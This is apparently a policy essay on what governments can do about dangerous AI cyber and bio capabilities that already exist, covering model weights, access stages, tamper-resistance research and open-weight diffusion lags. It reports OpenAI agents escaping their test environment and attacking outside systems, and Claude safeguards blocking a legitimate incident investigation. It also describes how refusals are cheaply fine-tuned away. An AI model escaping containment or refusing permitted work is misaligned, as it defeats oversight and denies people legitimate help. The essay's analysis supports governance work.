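# What governance can and cannot promise about dangerous AI capabilities that already exist

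## What does it mean to say that a dangerous AI capability already exists?

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI model can do that people could use to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to develop a biological weapon. Many proposed rules would limit which models a company may train next, or set conditions for training them. But some dangerous capabilities are already in use. Companies sell subscriptions to models that have them, offer such models to selected customers, or have published them as files that anyone can download. These are quite different ways for a capability to "exist", and what a government can do about it depends on where it exists and how many people have it.

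The differences are easiest to see in a single case, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Skilled people have done this work by hand for decades. AI agents are models that plan and carry out a task on their own, using software tools. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence, found that by October 2025 these agents could find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Finding a flaw helps both maintainers, who can repair it, and attackers, who can use it to break in.

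### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. During training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the International AI Safety Report, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer runs a request through the weights to produce an answer, without changing them.

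Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computing) to train. The same model can then run on a single cluster of only a few. Training has to push an enormous dataset through the network and repeatedly correct the weights, which takes weeks or months even with that many chips working in parallel. Running the trained model mainly requires enough chips to hold the weights in memory.

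Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need more than five GPUs. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) puts the practical minimum at eight, or about $200,000 of chips before the cost of servers. At two bytes per weight, the model needs eleven GPUs, or twelve for the longest inputs. Users can also rent the chips by the hour. Barnett puts the file size of the top downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

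A few GPUs can run one copy, but heavy use takes more computing power. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search of Linux, the operating system on much of the world's server hardware. In one run, OpenAI's model confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for model use, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. A search on that scale would take a very long time with eight GPUs.

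Barnett concludes that restricting inference is substantially harder than restricting training, since it would mean monitoring even small clusters. Small clusters are more numerous and less conspicuous than large ones, which makes them harder for a regulator to track.

### Capability, access and harm

Policy discussions tend to confuse capability, access and harm. A capability is what a model can do when someone competent uses it, regardless of who is allowed to use it. Access is the practical ability of a particular person or group to use that capability. Harm is the damage that results. Each can change while the others stay the same, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

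To measure a model's capability, evaluators often remove its safeguards, which stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation switched off the safeguards on leading closed models in July 2026, when they compared them with Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of building exploits against 41 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine, up from 24 per cent for the previous best downloadable model. The closed models scored much higher, but an ordinary customer, using them with safeguards on, would have got less from them than those scores suggest.

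A capability also comes in degrees that vary by task, so a claim that one exists is incomplete without the task. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for the US developer Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has strong abilities for building complete exploits unaided. It succeeded in 12 per cent of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14 per cent for Anthropic's own restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the two close to interchangeable on that task. That result does not carry over to whole attacks, which string many steps together across a network. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled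 tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and not identical test. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes this distinction in his definition of an adequate substitute, under which a second model may replace the first for finding vulnerabilities but not for breaking into a network.

Evidence of a capability may also come late. Lbath and colleagues date each capability from its first documented use on real software, and they treat that date as the latest it could have appeared. A model may have had the ability for months before anyone built the right tools around it and tried. This delay is a problem for downloadable models, because people already have copies by the time the capability is documented.

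Access is the most uneven of the three. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish it from release. Few people may have the hardware or skill to run a published model, while a simple chat window can make a closed model usable by people without either. Otto (2026) gives an example of the second effect in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*. He is a reporter with no coding experience, and in six hours he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on installed on more than 40,000 websites. He reported the flaw. Public records also suggest wider access. According to Lbath and colleagues, 10,326 different people or teams received credit for finding vulnerabilities in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Few of those records name the tool used, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

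Even a legitimate customer with an account can be denied a capability that a model has. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, and Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to downloadable models instead.

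The same break-in shows that a model can cause harm before anyone outside its developer has access to it. The agents were under evaluation inside OpenAI when they exploited an unknown flaw to leave their test environment. They then attacked outside systems without any human directing them.

So far, the records show capability spreading but do not show the attacks that people usually fear will follow. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Yet for vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit soon after publication, the median time until the US government listed them as exploited has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the companies that received early access to Mythos Preview, likewise found no evidence that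 attackers exploited the additional flaws. These findings are only partly reassuring, because Lbath and colleagues say the records cannot be used to distinguish between three explanations: defenders may have kept pace, attackers may not yet use these systems at scale, or attackers may use them in ways the catalogues miss. Individual cases of harm do exist. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's report from November 2025 of an intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

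### Five stages of existence

Governance also requires distinguishing capabilities by who could still take them away. The usual split between open and closed models is too coarse for this. The four tiers of access used by Lbath and colleagues (laboratory only, selected partners, public sign-up, downloadable) are a good start. A fifth stage covers capabilities that several developers can each produce independently.

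| Stage | Who can use the capability | Who could still withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one laboratory | The developer's own staff and systems | The developer, or a government with authority over it |
| Offered to selected partners | Organisations the developer has approved | The developer, provided the partners never held the weights |
| Hosted for the public | Anyone who can open an account | The developer or the company running the service |
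| Downloadable | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Nobody; websites can remove only the copies they host |
| Reproducible by several developers | The users of every such developer | No single actor; each developer would have to stop |

Laboratories hold capabilities that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) described five attack chains that an unreleased research model helped build, including one that takes over the Chrome browser after a single click. Anthropic could switch that model off tomorrow, but proving to a rival government that no copy survived would be much harder, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips.

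The second stage became familiar in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to around 50 companies and organisations, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026). OpenAI has since done much the same with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship model for authorised security work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that requests must by default come from approved networks. Under such an arrangement, the developer keeps the weights and can end a partner's access by closing its account. If partners receive the weights, Barnett thinks authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but could hardly verify that they had. The group of partners can also grow. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had reorganised its programmes into three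 tiers and widened them.

Hosting a capability publicly gives many more people access to it, but the host can still shut it down. Aikido Attack, for example, is a commercial agent that anyone can sign up for, and a security firm confirmed 96 per cent of the flaws the agent reported. The host of such a service can identify and block users, but it cannot recover output they already have. An exploit that a customer has obtained works just as well after the account is closed.

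Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in two stages within a month. It first gave the model to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, the company could still have decided not to publish the weights, but once it had published them, it had no more power over the copies than anyone else.

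Unlike the other four stages, reproducibility depends on how many independent sources a capability has, regardless of how widely any one model has spread. A capability can reach this stage while every model that has it remains on company servers. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed the later Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). From then on, shutting down Anthropic's model would have left exploit-writing available elsewhere.

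Stronger and weaker versions of a capability can also be at different stages at the same time. By November 2026, even downloadable models could find vulnerabilities without help, with about the accuracy of a human expert. In the evidence Lbath and colleagues collected, only unreleased models and models available only to partners had done this in code that experts had already searched for years. A government might still be able to withdraw the stronger version even when it can no longer recall the weaker one.

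### Reversing, reducing and delaying access

Officials who promise to "stop" a capability could mean any of three things, which Commey's notation helps to separate. For each actor *i*, let *T<sub>i</sub>* be the first moment that actor can use the capability, through the original model or an adequate substitute. Access is then 0 before *T<sub>i</sub>* and 1 from then on.

*Delaying* access means making *T<sub>i</sub>* later for someone who does not yet have the capability. Z.ai's two weeks delayed access, and so did Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

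*Reducing* access means that fewer actors have the capability on a given date than otherwise would, or that those who have it can do less with it or must pay more. A website that deletes its copies of a model reduces access, because some casual users will not look for it elsewhere.

*Reversing* access means turning the switch back to 0 for everyone who had the capability, and keeping it there. In Commey's equations this cannot happen, because the switch stays at 1 once an actor has access. This fits copied weights but is too strict for a hosted model, which a provider can cut off. Even then, the switch returns to 0 only for users who have no substitute. An order to close one service may thus reverse access to a model and reduce access to the capability, without affecting an attacker who has already downloaded something comparable.

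The following sections test all three promises. They start with reversal because it is the strongest promise a government could make, and test it against copied weights, independent development and the shutdown of a hosted model. They judge restrictions on models that are already public by whether they achieve reduction or delay, which depends on which actors a restriction reaches.

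## Why can published or stolen model weights not be taken back?

A government can order a website to delete a model's weights, and the website can do so within minutes, but this doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded. To reverse access for everyone, officials would have to find and delete every copy in every country, then show that none remained. They could not be sure that they had succeeded, even for a model that its developer never released.

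### How copies outlast a removal

A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy works as well as the original and runs without any contact with the developer. Anyone who has a copy can store it on an unplugged drive for years. They can also upload it again, so a site in another country may offer the model the day after the first site deletes it.

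For this reason, Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can withdraw every copy once the weights are public. They add that removing the weights from large hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face still hinders many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can look for a rehosted copy or use one stored earlier.

Flaws in downloadable models are hard to fix for the same reason. The provider of a hosted model can correct a flaw for all users at once, but the developer of a downloadable model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it, flaw included.

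The best-known case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA models in 2023. In February, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to hosting sites, but the files kept circulating because a torrent has no central server from which to remove them. Meta's application process controlled who received the first copies, but not who received copies made from those. In July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for general download.

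Licence terms do not solve this problem. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models have "no undo button" and that developers often cannot enforce their licences. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A developer can enforce a licence in court only against a user it can identify and sue, and a foreign military is unlikely to be such a user.

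Stolen weights would be just as hard to recover as published ones, and probably more dangerous, because the most capable models are usually closed. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (The LLaMA leak was not a break-in, since Meta had already begun giving the weights to outsiders.) This record is only mildly reassuring, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never notice. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers could make some security improvements quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

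### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Suppose that a company trains a dangerous model, never releases it, and agrees to destroy it. Barnett thinks a rival government might not be able to confirm that the company had done so, even if it had deleted every copy.

He begins his argument by noting that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips. The developer also saves many checkpoints, snapshots of the weights taken at intervals, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. By the end of training, the finished model and slightly less trained versions of it exist in many places. An inspector would have to account for all of them, since a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model.

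One possible answer is to keep a tamper-proof log of every copy from the first day of training. Barnett does not think this would be enough, because somebody could extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace such as a chip's power consumption that reveals something about the data the chip is processing. Outsiders might try this, but the developer would find it much easier because it has the hardware in its own buildings. The developer would also have a motive to keep its model, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and it might suspect its rivals of keeping theirs.

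A company can prove that it has a model by running it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have one. Inspectors could watch it destroy a thousand drives and still not know whether another copy existed. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and he considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If a company created one, he thinks authorities would at minimum have to monitor its inference and watch for weights leaving its systems. Even that might come too late, because someone could have copied the weights before the monitoring began.

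Barnett sets a demanding standard of proof because he is concerned with rival states and with models so dangerous that a single hidden copy matters. A regulator dealing with a company under domestic law can often accept weaker proof. Audits, sworn statements and protection for whistleblowers could make it likely that the company had deleted its model, and penalties could discourage cheating. That may be enough for a domestic order, but it would not be enough for a treaty under which one state gives up a military advantage on the assumption that the other has done the same.

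The nearest technical work is on the narrower problem of proving that a company has removed particular training data from a model. *ZK-APEX* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The owner then proves that it produced new weights by the agreed removal procedure. Every later use of the model must refer to the commitment for the new weights.

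This guarantee covers only the model in use, and only if somebody enforces the rule. ZK-APEX explicitly excludes physical deletion of the old weights from its scope, and describes secure deletion as a hard problem that often requires trusted hardware. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out a more basic weakness in an earlier system, whose users could not check whether the updated model was the one answering them.

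Such proofs could become useful for hosted models, since a government might one day require a provider to prove that its service runs only an approved version. But that proof would not show whether someone has a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

### Do refusals survive release?

A developer that cannot recall its model's weights can try to make them safe before they are published or stolen. The filters that a host places around a model are little help, because they are separate programs that a user running the model at home can leave out. Any lasting safeguard has to be built into the weights themselves, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. However, anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, and this can undo the refusals.

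Models' refusals of harmful requests hold up badly against tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, they searched for the settings that did the most damage. They counted only results where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since an incompetent model is of little use to an attacker. They rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the models complied. Under the most damaging attack on each, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added special defences.

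Papers proposing such defences frequently claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (small rounds of adjustments to the weights), according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art methods for unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model, have consistently failed within dozens of steps. A government should therefore be sceptical of a developer's claim of tamper resistance until outsiders have tried to break the defence.

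Removing refusals no longer takes much skill either. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* describes tests in May 2026 in which the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice used freely available software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave instructions for a chemical attack. Google replied that this is a known problem with all open models, and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch.

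Such evaluations are most informative if they cover the altered model as well as the published one. OpenAI made a serious attempt at this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a model of that quality from scratch.

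The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to specialise in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to specialise in hacking, using 264 security puzzles. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's own closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

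In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though not by much. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The altered model still scored below o3, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add a little biological capability to what was already available, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

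The refusals did not affect that conclusion, since the researchers had removed them at the start. The release looked acceptable because the underlying model was not capable enough to cross OpenAI's threshold and because similar models were already public. Both conditions can change, and by 2026 the downloadable GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at building exploits. The same test on a newer model could well have a different result.

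Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was imperfect. They did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. On the other hand, their training data were limited and the tools they gave the model were simple. Better tools could draw more capability out of the same weights years after publication, when the developer can do nothing about it. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models, because many small additions can together take open-weight models past a dangerous threshold without any one release standing out.

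### Can a model stay ignorant?

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it from the training data. Mild filtering seems to do little. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without the cut.

Stricter filtering works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. In the strictest version, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which was 8 to 10 per cent of the documents. The resulting models knew much less about the subject and did no worse elsewhere. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant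 text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

The models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation because many people now use models that can search the web or read documents. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with other defences, but none of those they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents to consult.

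*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of the 10,000 steps at less than $100. A single run would take about ten hours on one high-end chip and cost about $50. The attacker would also need a suitable collection of text and the knowledge to fine-tune a model, which are more serious obstacles than the price.

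Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, found much the same in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations, and developers typically publish the weights. When the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, the models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else. The effect was larger in bigger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

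It is also unclear whether filtering slows relearning at all. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the models from Deep Ignorance and attributes their apparent resistance to the numerical form of the weights rather than to the missing knowledge. If this is right, a filtered model still starts out without the knowledge, but a developer cannot infer from this that the model will be slow to learn it.

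The most encouraging recent result is in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Glarou and Jaggi filtered the training data and also, at regular intervals during training, pushed the model away from the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest model, which had about one billion weights, restoring the medical knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone. In their smallest model it took only three times as much, so the method may work better in larger models.

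But 20 times as much was still only about two million tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the original training data. The one-terabyte models that people download today are also about a thousand times larger than the one Glarou and Jaggi tested. Whether the trend continues that far is an open question that matters to anyone who hopes to publish capable models safely.

I expect filtering to help less with hacking than with biology, although these experiments did not test this. Text about pathogens is fairly distinct, so a developer can remove it without much loss. But exploiting software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, which is one of the main things customers want from a model.

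The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reflects this mixed evidence. It describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, but also says that society cannot rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

### What hardware costs and ordinary habits still prevent

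Not everyone with an internet connection can use a published model for harm, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Holding one terabyte of weights takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $325,000 at the price implied by Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning such a model takes even more memory. The $50 run described above was for a model of 6.9 billion weights. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the same run on a model of a trillion weights would cost about $7,000. That is a rough guess that leaves out the work of setting up a much larger system, but it is more than most curious individuals would spend.

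But renting the chips for an afternoon costs far less than buying them, and smaller models run on much cheaper machines. Hardware costs therefore reduce the number of people who can use the most capable published models, but a company, a criminal group or a state can still afford to run them.

Most users also have no wish to alter a model, and Bengio and colleagues note that many lack the skill or incentive to remove its safeguards. The refusals built into a published model keep working for these people, and may stop someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse. This is a good reason for developers to keep training models to refuse, even though a determined attacker can undo the training.

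But users do not have to alter a model themselves. According to Futurism, the creator of the software used in the Financial Times tests says that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that others have downloaded those models 13 million times. One person can account for several downloads, and many users probably just want a model that refuses less often. Still, the figures show that one person can remove safeguards for thousands of others. The skill needed to alter a model then stops only people who do not know that altered copies exist or do not care to look for them. It offers the least protection against the well-funded attacker whom Wallace and colleagues had in mind.

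## If no copy leaked, how soon would others have the same capability?

Even if a developer secures its weights perfectly and never publishes them, its rivals can still build a model that does the same things, and they may be closer to doing so than outsiders know. In April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* repeated a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a model comparable to Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, some observers argued that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of standard hacking tests.

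The diffusion lag is the time between the first system to show a capability and the first comparable system in a wider class. For governments, the most important such class is open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

### How a second developer catches up

The most direct way to match a capability is to train another model on the same skill. Axios reported that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits the method well because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit works.

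Z.ai improved its model's abilities without a new base model. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in none.

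Published research reduces the work needed to reproduce a capability. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but disclosed little about its training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and a paper describing the training method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Other developers could then start from DeepSeek's method. Even an announcement without technical details helps rivals, because they learn from it that a line of research can succeed.

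Training a model to a given capability also takes less computation over time, because algorithms and data improve. Developers measure this computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log *r* years. If a model needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, another developer could match it with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after about 2.1 years if *r* is 3, or about 7 months if *r* is 60.

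If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the original run would cost about $14 million and the later one about $1.4 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to both, but far more companies can afford the second sum than the first.

Nobody has settled which rate is nearer the truth. The best-known estimate, from 2024, is that the requirement halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year. A factor of 60 is at the upper end of more recent estimates, which look for the lowest requirement among later models that match an older leading one. Part of the disagreement is over what to count. A later model may match an older one because of better algorithms, but also because its developer copied from a stronger model or trained narrowly for the test. The high estimates include all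 of this, so they are more relevant to when others will catch up, but a poor measure of algorithms alone. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year, or tenfold in about 11 months. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so this figure does not settle how fast the requirement for training is falling.

Distillation is the route that causes the most political trouble. A developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only an account, not the stronger model's weights. This works because the answers contain the results of expensive training, which the developer then doesn't have to repeat. A company can largely close this route by keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is therefore unlikely to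 have learned to write exploits from Mythos Preview's answers, though Z.ai could have used other models' answers.

### The accusation against Moonshot

In a July 2026 post on X, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released about a week earlier. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken both US export rules and the American laboratories' terms of service.

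Even if the accusation is true and Moonshot distilled Fable, most of Kimi K3's ability could have come from Moonshot's own training. A developer's usage records might show that accounts linked to a rival collected millions of answers, but they would not show how much those answers improved the rival's model.

Kimi K3's test results also count against simple copying. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) broke down the model's results on the V8 exploit test by how far each attempt got. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Whatever Moonshot may have taken from Fable, it did not include the most dangerous hacking skill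 of the best American models. One likely reason is that distillation can copy only what a hosted model outputs, and the host's safeguards block much of the output that would show this skill.

A distilled model may surpass its teacher. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* discusses GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model that critics accused of being a distillation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on a private test, a result that copying alone would not produce. The test required models to rediscover and exploit real vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank.

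Others dispute whether distillation is wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants action against what he calls industrial distillation, which he sees as a way for Chinese companies to get around limits on chips. His critics call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Nvidia's chief executive responded to the Moonshot affair by arguing that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. That argument opposes a ban but doesn't address the factual claim.

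Even if the accusation is entirely true, stopping distillation would not stop the capability from spreading. Commey models this by giving each route *j* its own rate *λ<sub>ij</sub>*, the chance per year that actor *i* gets an adequate substitute that way. The actor has the capability as soon as any one route succeeds, so *T<sub>i</sub>* = min<sub>*j*</sub> *T<sub>ij</sub>*, and if the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose that independent training and distillation would each take a year on average. An actor pursuing both would succeed after six months on average, because either one might finish early. A perfectly enforced ban on distillation would then add six months. The routes are not actually independent, since both need chips and skilled staff, but closing one route still delays an actor only until another succeeds.

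### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure a lag is to take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model with about the same scores, and count the months between their releases. AISI did this for hacking in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks that range from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran the models through simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

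CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score, using a method like the one exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. CAISI estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so success on a hard task counts for more. It then looks for when leading American models had the same score. Epoch AI has a similar general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a separate one for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the hacking index to place GLM-5.3.

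Lyptus Research measured how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete. Its comparison used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Lbath and colleagues instead looked for documented use on real software. They dated the first system of any kind that could find and confirm vulnerabilities without human help, then the first open-weight system that could do so equally well. They applied two standards of accuracy, a lower one that required most of a system's findings to be correct and a higher one that required them to be correct about as often as an expert's. They also compared the best open and closed models on twelve security benchmarks, fitting parallel trend lines to the scores and measuring the time between them.

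| Estimate | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Real software, most findings correct | About 10 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Real software, expert accuracy | About 14 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (range 5.4 to 10) |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
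| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all capabilities | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all capabilities | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | All capabilities, average since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | About 5.7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

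The longest lags in the table partly reflect delays in documentation. For expert accuracy, Lbath and colleagues measure from August 2025, when researchers reported that an AI system had confirmed 97 per cent of the new flaws it had found in Android apps. They measure to October 2026, when a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro reported flaws in a real codebase and 94.5 per cent of its reports proved correct. But CAISI had already evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, so for about six of the fourteen months the model was available but nobody had published such a result with it.

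For this reason Lbath and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds. This is reasonable, but the true lags could be longer, because a leading laboratory may have used a capability for months before reporting it. If they set aside the earliest source at either end, the ten-month lag for finding flaws could be anything from about eight to sixteen months.

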